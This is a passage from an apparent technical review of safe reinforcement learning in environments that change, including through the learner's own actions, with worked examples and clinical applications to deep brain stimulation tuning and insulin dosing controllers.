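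Their measure of lost reward is also unsuitable when the agent causes the change. It compares each episode's policy with the best policy for the environment in that episode. The robot that always runs would have a perfect score, because running earns more than walking every day, however worn the motors are. The measure leaves out the reward that the robot loses by wearing out its motors.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) defines safety relative to an existing policy, such as a doctor's initial prescription. Its four-step method, SPIN, may replace that policy only if, with probability at least 1 − α, the new one will perform no worse in a given future episode.

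1. Estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the candidate would choose it 90 per cent of the time, episodes with that action get a weight of 1.8.
2. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it into the future.
3. Choose the candidate whose forecast has the highest lower bound, using only part of the data.
4. Test the choice on the remaining data. Adopt it only if its lower bound is above the upper bound for the existing policy.

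The split matters because the best of many forecasts is probably a lucky one, so testing it on the data used to choose it would give too favourable a result.

Assuming that the transition probabilities change slowly does little to limit changes in a policy's performance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a shift of 0.001 in these probabilities per episode could change a policy's total discounted reward by 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. SPIN therefore assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. It also assumes that past actions do not influence how the environment changes. SPIN guarantees performance only relative to the existing policy, so if that policy becomes harmful, SPIN may keep it or replace it with one that is no worse but still harmful.

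### When past actions shape the future

The walking and running robot shows why the last of those assumptions matters. Suppose it has run on 80 per cent of days and walked on the rest, and each run lowers the later returns of both gaits by 5 per cent. The return from walking has then fallen by about 4 per cent a day on average, and is now 8. If the robot only walks for the next ten days, the return will stay at 8 because walking causes no wear, but a method that extends the past trend would predict a drop to 5.3.

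Chandak and colleagues later developed OPEN, a method for this case. They describe the system as a sequence of partially observable MDPs, each of which depends on the previous one and on what the agent did in it. The system may change in any way, as long as the rule governing the changes stays fixed. More precisely, let J_i(π) be the expected return of policy π in episode i, and let π′ be the policy the agent follows in that episode. OPEN assumes that J_i(π) and π′ alone determine the probability distribution of J_{i+1}(π).

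This uses performance as a proxy for the hidden condition, which does not always work. Two patients may have equally weak grips today, one from temporary fatigue and the other from weak muscles, and the same session could affect them differently. Chandak and colleagues also allow the prediction to use several past returns, which can distinguish such patients if their histories differ.

OPEN reweights the data twice. The first weighting, as in SPIN, estimates the return that the policy being evaluated would have received in each episode. The second corrects for how the agent's actual behaviour changed the next episode. To evaluate a policy of always walking, the method gives each day of walking a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each day of running a weight of 0. Only pairs of successive walking days then count, about 4 per cent of all pairs, and each has a combined weight of 25. From these pairs,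 the method correctly estimates that a day of walking leaves the next day's return unchanged.

Such large weights make the estimates noisy, and noise in the input of a regression biases its slope towards zero. If the noise and the true returns had equal mean squares, the estimated slope would be half the true one. OPEN therefore predicts each return from the previous one and uses this smoothed prediction in place of the noisy estimate. Chandak and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true relationship as the data accumulate, if that relationship is linear and the policy that collected the data had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take.

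Tests of OPEN used the toy robot, a car whose engine weakened with use, a diabetes simulator that changed only through outside causes, and air ambulances affected by both outside events and their own wear. OPEN often predicted future returns much better than a method designed for outside changes and methods that ignored change or used only recent data. When the system changed quickly, noise could still make OPEN's errors large.

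Before anyone adopts a policy, OPEN can indicate that it would wear out the system. But OPEN does not choose policies, and its theorem gives no safety margin for a finite amount of data. It also cannot assess an action until someone has tried it and collected data, and its proof does not cover whether collecting those data is safe.

### Policies that change their own environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a different relationship between policy and environment. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with its own transition model P_π and reward r_π. For example, a recommender system changes what its users like, and pedestrians behave differently once self-driving cars are on the road. Let V(π, π′) be the total reward of following π in the environment that π′ produces. There are then two natural meanings of "best":

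- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π).
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy earns more in the environment that π produces.

The two can differ widely. Suppose a robot's motors overheat when it runs regularly and cool down again when it walks.

| Policy that shaped the environment | Return from walking | Return from running |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8 | 10 |
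| Running | 5 | 6 |

Walking is performatively optimal because it has a return of 8, compared with 6 for running. But walking is not stable, since a robot with cool motors would earn more by running. Running is stable, since it earns more than walking even with hot motors. If engineers repeatedly collect data and retrain the robot, it will switch from walking to running and keep running, with a return of 6.

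Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution exists if the rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the policy's behaviour. Repeated retraining converges to such a solution if the objective includes a penalty that is strong enough to prevent abrupt changes of policy. The required strength is

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and transitions are to the policy. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that do not change at all, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If there are five actions and rewards are at most 1, the penalty is then at least 76,000, while the total reward is at most 10. A policy trained in this way would almost ignore the reward.

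In practice, much smaller penalties can be enough. In a simulated grid world where one agent steered and others could overrule it, retraining with λ = 1 converged when the others responded smoothly but not when they responded abruptly. Mandal and colleagues also prove that the result of retraining approaches the performatively optimal policy as ε_r and ε_p approach zero, so the guarantee is strongest when the policy hardly affects its environment.

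*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence proof to systems described by a limited number of features, even if they have infinitely many states. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets the optimal policy instead of the stable one. The optimal policy would be the right goal for the overheating robot.

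The framework of Mandal and colleagues includes no safety constraint. Dangerous squares in the grid world only reduce the reward, and nothing prevents a harmful policy during retraining. The framework also assumes that the environment depends only on the current policy. This assumption fits motors that cool down after a return to walking, but not lasting motor wear, which OPEN can represent.

### Can the learner keep up?

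In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes that a state should count as unsafe if the environment will change there faster than the agent can adapt, even if the state is harmless in itself. In a driving simulation, this reduced violations mainly in short periods around a change.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compares how fast an agent must adapt to a predicted change with how fast it can adapt. If a setting will become painful in four sessions and the agent needs six to learn a replacement, the ratio of required to achievable speed is 1.5, and any value above 1 is a warning. The paper also separates the remaining budget for total harm from hard limits on single actions. Both proposals depend on a forecast of the change, so an unexpected change could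 still cause harm.

Even an agent that adapts soon enough may forget what it learned about safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares existing algorithms on this problem, but only for changes the agent can detect and for soft constraints, which permit some violations.

### Measuring the condition instead

If the changing condition can be measured, adding it to the state keeps the safety function fixed. Let w be the condition of the robot's motors, which starts at 1 and must not fall below 0.6. Each run multiplies w by 0.95, so the robot can run nine times, after which w is 0.63. A method such as SafeMPC could learn the effect of running and stay within the limit, with standing still as its backup.

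A known limit on how fast w falls would also protect a robot that cannot measure w but can determine how safe its next run would be. With a limit of 0.05 per run, it would again stop after nine runs. But only a planner with access to w can predict that the number of runs is limited and save them for the days when they are worth most.

The following table compares what each approach needs and what it guarantees.

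| Approach | Change it covers | What someone must know | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVSafeOpt | Outside causes | The maximum rate of change; B; a seed | Every trial is safe, as long as a certified setting remains |
| ST-SafeMDP | Outside causes | The same, and where each action leads | Every selected state is safe |
| Ding and Lavaei | Outside causes | The total amount of change | A limit on the long-run total violation |
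| SPIN | Smooth outside causes | The form of the trend; an existing safe policy | Each update is no worse than the existing policy |
| OPEN | Outside causes and past actions | That past returns predict the next one | None |
| Performative reinforcement learning | The current policy | How sensitive the environment is | None |
| Condition in the state, with SafeMPC | Past actions, under fixed rules | The condition at every step; a backup controller | Every step is safe |

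The approach in the last row is workable for a few measurable quantities, such as temperature, charge or wear. It also needs a condition in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. A robot can stand still, but a system that deteriorates even at rest may have no such condition. The resets that Brogat-Motte and colleagues rely on do not solve the problem either, because a drone's motors stay worn after someone carries it back to its starting point.

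When the condition cannot be measured, no known method guarantees safety at every step of learning while the agent's own actions change the safety function. TVSafeOpt comes closest. Its limit L_t holds whatever causes the change, as long as it allows for the most damaging action. But the proof for the GP intervals assumes that the safety function is fixed in advance for all times, which is false if its later values depend on the agent's actions.

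One could avoid that difficulty by adding a time limit to LoSBO's rule and leaving the GP out of the safety decision. After a reading y at setting x, a setting x′ would be safe τ sessions later if

y − E − L d(x, x′) − L_t τ ≥ h,

with E as the largest possible measurement error and L_t now constant. With a reading of 1.5 at 2.0 mA, E = 0.2, L = 2 and L_t = 0.1, settings up to 2.4 mA would still be certified after five sessions, compared with 2.65 mA at first. If the three limits were correct, every certified trial would be safe, even if earlier trials had caused the change. But the rule does not plan ahead, so a series of safe trials could still leave the patient in a condition where no setting is safe any more.

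## 2018–2026: Patients who change under treatment

Clinicians can rarely measure a patient's condition the way engineers can often measure wear in a motor. The patient may also be changing for several reasons at once and at very different speeds.

The fastest changes are after-effects of the last treatment. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, and is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, switched stimulation off for ten minutes before each session to let the effect of the old setting wear off. They also asked patients to go without their tremor or Parkinson's drugs for at least twelve hours. In psychiatric uses of DBS, the response takes longer to judge. Nagrale,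 Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, describe settings being changed weeks apart, based on noisy self-reports.

Other changes in patients repeat in cycles. *Chronic intracranial recordings in the globus pallidus reveal circadian rhythms* describes a daily cycle in a brain region that deep brain stimulation (DBS) targets in Parkinson's disease. *Embedding digital chronotherapy into bioelectronic medicines* also describes weekly and monthly rhythms in the body, as well as rhythms shorter than a day.

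The slowest changes may continue indefinitely. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Tremor*, a review, warns that patients could build up a tolerance to continuous stimulation and lose its benefit. This matters for implants that run for years. Changes can also be part of recovery. *A role for neuromorphic processors in therapeutic nervous system stimulation* cites the suggestion that spinal stimulation restores movement by remodelling the surviving circuits, and recommends a controller that adapts to this remodelling over the life of the implant.

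If a patient's tremor returns after two years of DBS, the disease may have progressed or the brain may have grown tolerant of the stimulation. Clinicians often respond to progression by raising the amplitude, which reaches more of the target region, but this could make tolerance worse. Pausing stimulation might help clinicians tell which has happened, but the patient would have to live with the tremor during the pause.

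### Learning a patient's limits in one session

Sarikhani and colleagues avoided slow change by finishing the search within a session. They tested 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. For ten of them, a clinician set the maximum amplitude for each electrode contact. In a second phase, a version of SafeOpt learned the limits for seven patients, including two of those ten.

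The algorithm chose the contacts and the amplitude. A smartwatch scored tremor from 0 to 4, and patients rated side effects such as tingling or muscle spasms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The algorithm minimised the change in tremor plus a penalty of 1 for mild side effects, 4 for moderate ones and 5 for severe ones. A setting that reduced tremor by 2 points but caused mild tingling therefore scored −1, the same as one that reduced tremor by 1 point without side effects.

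A separate safety limit required severity to stay below 3, which excluded only severe side effects. The penalty steered the search away from moderate ones. Each of the four contacts had its own Gaussian process for severity, and the safe seed was 1 volt on each.

Sarikhani and colleagues certified settings from the confidence intervals alone, without a Lipschitz constant. Because this version of SafeOpt expands more aggressively, they also capped each increase in amplitude. With single contacts, the next increase could be at most 1 volt if there were no side effects and 0.5 volts if they were mild. After moderate or severe side effects, the amplitude on that contact could not rise further.

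These caps serve much the same purpose as a Lipschitz constant. A step of 1 volt from a setting without side effects is safe if severity rises by less than 3 points per volt, and a neurologist can judge whether that limit is plausible. The confidence intervals are less well justified, because the algorithm refitted their prior mean to the readings it had selected. Berkenkamp and colleagues had fixed their model beforehand to avoid such errors.

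The search took 15.1 settings on average with the clinician's limits and 17.7 with learned limits. An earlier grid search in other patients had needed 25.2. Tremor was comparable under the best automated setting and the patient's usual setting. Of the seven patients with learned limits, three preferred the automated setting, one preferred the usual setting and three had no preference. Patients and examiners knew which setting was active during this final comparison.

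The abstract calls the system safe but gives no count of severe side effects. Even if none of the seven patients had one, the true risk per patient could still be as high as about 35 per cent. The patients were unusually suitable for a method that assumes a fixed response, because they had received their implants between 30 and 105 months earlier and clinicians had already optimised their settings. A patient in the first weeks after surgery might respond less predictably.

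### Tests in animals

Animal research can test more directly whether an algorithm crosses a harmful limit. *SAFE-OPT* (2024), whose algorithm has almost the same name as the 2015 one, studied rats in which strong stimulation impaired performance on a spatial memory task, at a threshold that differed between animals. The researchers used a simulation based on data from a first group to configure the algorithm, then ran it on new rats. It found a high amplitude that did not harm performance, without ever exceeding an animal's threshold, and needed about as many trials as an optimiser without a safety limit.

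Using data from earlier subjects is a practical way to choose the kernel settings, but it works only if the next subject resembles them. Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, had no such data and tested SafeOpt on an artificial response function that they designed to be biologically plausible.

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* adjusted the stimulation amplitude after every trial to shorten reaction times in six rats. In all six, the search converged on an amplitude above zero, comparable to the one found by testing the whole range. The model treated reaction time as a function of the current amplitude only. Because the amplitude changed every few seconds, any after-effect of the previous one would count as noise.

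Bonizzato, Guay Hottin and colleagues tuned stimulation of the motor cortex and spinal cord in rats and monkeys (*Autonomous optimization of neuroprosthetic stimulation parameters*, 2023). Choinière, Guay-Hottin and colleagues published a protocol for the method (*Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats*, 2024). Researchers implant an array of electrodes in the hindlimb area of the motor cortex, and the algorithm looks for the stimulation that produces the strongest target movement, measured by the muscles' electrical activity. This measure does not reveal pain, and neither did the one in the rat data used to test SafeOpt in 2015.

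In *Online Bayesian Optimization of Nerve Stimulation*, Wernisch, Edwards and colleagues (2024) stimulated the vagus nerve, which influences heart rate, in pigs under surgery. Their method quickly found settings that produced a target heart rate. They report that its uncertainty estimates "helped" to avoid stimulation outside a safe range, which is weaker than claiming that stimulation never left that range.

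*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* applied the search for leg movements to an electrode array implanted in a human spinal cord. A neural network compressed maps of the electric field into 16 numbers, and the algorithm searched over their values. Of the methods compared, this one had the highest share of safe choices and the lowest total violation. This is consistent with its looser safety rule, which allows individual violations.

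### Following a daily rhythm

All these searches treat the patient's response as fixed. Fleming, Pont Sanchis and colleagues (2023), in *From dawn till dusk*, dropped that assumption, but only in simulation. They modelled tremor as 50 oscillators, which represent nerve cells that tend to fire in step. A pulse at the right phase of the rhythm pushes the oscillators out of step and reduces the simulated tremor, while a pulse at the wrong phase increases it. The best phase drifted over 30 simulated days, moved back and forth once a day, or did both.

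The algorithm multiplies its ordinary kernel by

(1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2) × exp(−2 sin²(π|t − t′|/T)/l²).

The first factor makes old readings count for less, as in the last section. The second treats readings from the same time of day as similar. With a period T of 24 hours and l = 1, the second factor alone gives readings twelve hours apart a correlation of 0.14 and readings a day apart a correlation of 1.

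In all three cases, this method stayed closer to the best phase than an optimiser that assumed no change. When the real rhythm's period differed from the expected one, both the periodic factor alone and a fixed timetable failed. Adding the forgetting factor largely solved the problem because it let the algorithm rely on its latest readings.

The best forgetting rate was ε = 0.22, but the periodic factor made no difference at any value above 0.04. The algorithm took 100 readings a day, so at ε = 0.04 a reading from the same time yesterday has a correlation of only 0.96^50, or 0.13, with the current one, and at ε = 0.22 the correlation is almost zero.

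This creates a conflict between tracking the best setting and certifying a safe one. In the last section's example, a single reading could certify a setting only while its correlation with the present was at least 0.9. For yesterday morning's reading to certify the same setting this morning, ε could be no more than about 0.002, a hundredth of the value that tracked best. Forgetting that slowly would be dangerous if the patient were also changing from week to week.

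Fleming and colleagues set no safety limit. Their algorithm starts with twelve evenly spaced phases, about half of which increase the simulated tremor. It also tests 3,000 settings over the 30 days, compared with at most 30 per round in Sarikhani and colleagues' study. An implant could take that many readings only if it could measure symptoms itself, for example from brain signals or a motion sensor.

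### Insulin: when the last dose is part of the state

Type 1 diabetes shows more clearly how treatment moves a patient between states. The body makes too little insulin, so patients inject it, usually before meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. High blood sugar is also harmful, but *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls it minor in comparison, citing evidence that severe hypoglycaemia can triple a patient's five-year mortality.

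The right dose depends on earlier doses. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and two patients both have a reading of 200 and a target of 100. Each appears to need 2 units. The first has no insulin left from earlier injections, so 2 units bring the reading to 100. The second still has 1.5 units active, which alone would lower the reading to 125. Two more units would take it to 25, far below the usual threshold of 70 for hypoglycaemia.

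Glucose and active insulin together therefore come much closer to an adequate state than glucose alone. An insulin pump records its doses, so a controller can estimate how much insulin is still active. A stimulator also records what it has delivered, but nobody has an equally good rule for calculating a patient's tolerance from that record.

The 2017 paper improves a patient's dosing policy with a method similar to SPIN. Its algorithm takes a list of candidate policies and several constraints, and each constraint has its own required confidence. It removes every candidate that fails a constraint and returns the best of the rest. The constraint on hypoglycaemia can therefore require more confidence than the one on high blood sugar.

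A more recent controller, TSODE, checks individual doses. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes its three parts:

1. A learned policy proposes a dose.
2. A neural network forecasts the resulting glucose curve.
3. A safety layer widens the forecast by a margin based on past forecasting errors, and reduces or rejects the dose if glucose could fall too low.

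Suppose the policy proposes a dose of 3 units, for which the forecast is 60 with a margin of 20. The lowest plausible value is 40, so the safety layer intervenes. At 2.4 units, the forecast rises to 90 and the lowest plausible value to 70, so that dose is acceptable. The margin comes from conformal prediction and may be too narrow on an unusual day, such as after hard exercise.

In a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, TSODE kept glucose in the target range for longer and cut the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60 per cent compared with other controllers. If another controller caused five episodes a month, TSODE could still cause nearly two.

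*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses diabetes to study whether safe behaviour carries over to conditions unlike those in training. In its simulator, the agent recommends both insulin and meals, and simple rules block some of its actions. One rule requires 60 minutes between doses, which reduces the overlap in their effects but does not remove it. If 4 units wear off evenly over four hours, 3 units are still active after one hour. The simulator signals to the agent when it blocks an action, since otherwise the agent might attribute the next glucose reading to a dose the patient never received. It also assumes that patients follow every recommendation, which real patients do not.

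| Study | Subjects | Harm constrained | Response modelled as | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarikhani and colleagues | 15 patients, 7 with learned limits | Severe side effects | Fixed during a session | No count in the abstract |
| *SAFE-OPT* | Rats | Impaired spatial memory | Fixed | None |
| Fleming and colleagues | Simulation of 50 oscillators | None | Drifting, periodic or both | No limit to violate |
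| TSODE | Simulated patients | Hypoglycaemia | Dependent on earlier doses | Risk over 60% lower than with other controllers |

The two studies in the table that model a changing response are both simulations.

### Why a patient is harder than a rover

A side effect may appear only after the algorithm has moved on to another setting, whereas a rover can measure a slope before driving onto it, and the slope will still be there the next day. Suppose a stimulation setting of 2 volts causes a severe side effect after 20 minutes, and each test lasts five minutes. An algorithm that is allowed to raise the amplitude by 1 volt at a time could test 3, 4 and 5 volts before anyone noticed the side effect. The clinician would then not know which setting caused it, and the algorithm would probably attribute it to the last one and keep 2 volts in its safe set.

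Waiting longer between tests solves this problem but reduces the number of trials. If each psychiatric setting took three weeks to judge, a search of 17 settings would last almost a year. By then the patient may have changed, making the first readings out of date. Nagrale and colleagues therefore propose a faster, objective measure of how stimulation affects the relevant brain circuit, so that each test would take seconds or minutes. This would make the benefit quicker to assess, but it would not detect a side effect that takes weeks to develop.

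Small benefits take even more readings to detect. If two settings differ by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, it takes about 90 readings of each before the difference is twice its standard error. In simulations, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* found that standard Bayesian optimisation performs poorly when effects are small, as they are in most neurological and psychiatric applications. The optimiser tested the edges of the permitted range too often because its model was most uncertain there. In a patient, one of those edges is the strongest permitted current. Slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure, and the safe limit differs between patients.

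Returning to a safe state is also less reliable. A clinician can switch off a stimulator at once, but this does not necessarily end a seizure that has already begun. Nobody can remove injected insulin, although sugar can counteract it. In SafeMDP's terms, eating sugar provides a safe return only if it works before glucose crosses the limit. Stimulation can also remodel the spinal cord, perhaps irreversibly.

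### Who should choose the next setting?

These difficulties support the case for a fixed protocol. A clinician who raises the amplitude in small steps, waits after each one and watches the patient can notice harms that no safety function covers. The procedure is also the same for every patient, so errors are easier to trace. The results so far do not show that algorithms find better treatments, since the automated settings for tremor only matched those of experts. According to *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation*, patients are likely to have little tolerance for exploration. A patient who is already doing well also has little to gain from it.

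Adaptive devices can also add to the clinician's work. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* (Wilkins, Melbourne and colleagues, 2023) discusses several parameters that someone has to set before stimulation can adjust to a patient's needs.

Clinicians see little of their patients, which is one reason to use adaptive algorithms. They choose settings during daytime visits, and the settings then usually stay the same until the next visit. Fleming and colleagues argue that this can leave patients with too much stimulation at some times and too little at others. A fixed setting assumes that the patient will not change, so it can become harmful even if no one tries a new one. Programming can also take months of visits, which is hard on patients who live far from a specialist.

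Software and people can divide the work of adjusting stimulation in several ways. In *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients* (2022), Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues had an algorithm suggest settings while sensors and a clinician both assessed the response. Sarikhani and colleagues let the software change settings by itself, but it checked each new setting before sending it to the implant and allowed a manual override. An override protects against harms that people notice in time, so it is much more useful for muscle spasms than for slow changes in mood.

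For daily rhythms, a timetable is simpler than continuous learning. *DyNeuMo Mk-2* presents an implant that combines a daily schedule with rapid responses to events such as seizures. *A clinical grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity* demonstrates a device that switches its control settings by time of day, but notes that the best settings for the night are largely unknown. A limit that a patient tolerated in a clinic at 11 a.m. may not hold at 3 a.m., so the safest approach for now is probably to run a supervised search at each relevant time of day, let the implant use only the settings that passed, and repeat the tests as the patient changes.
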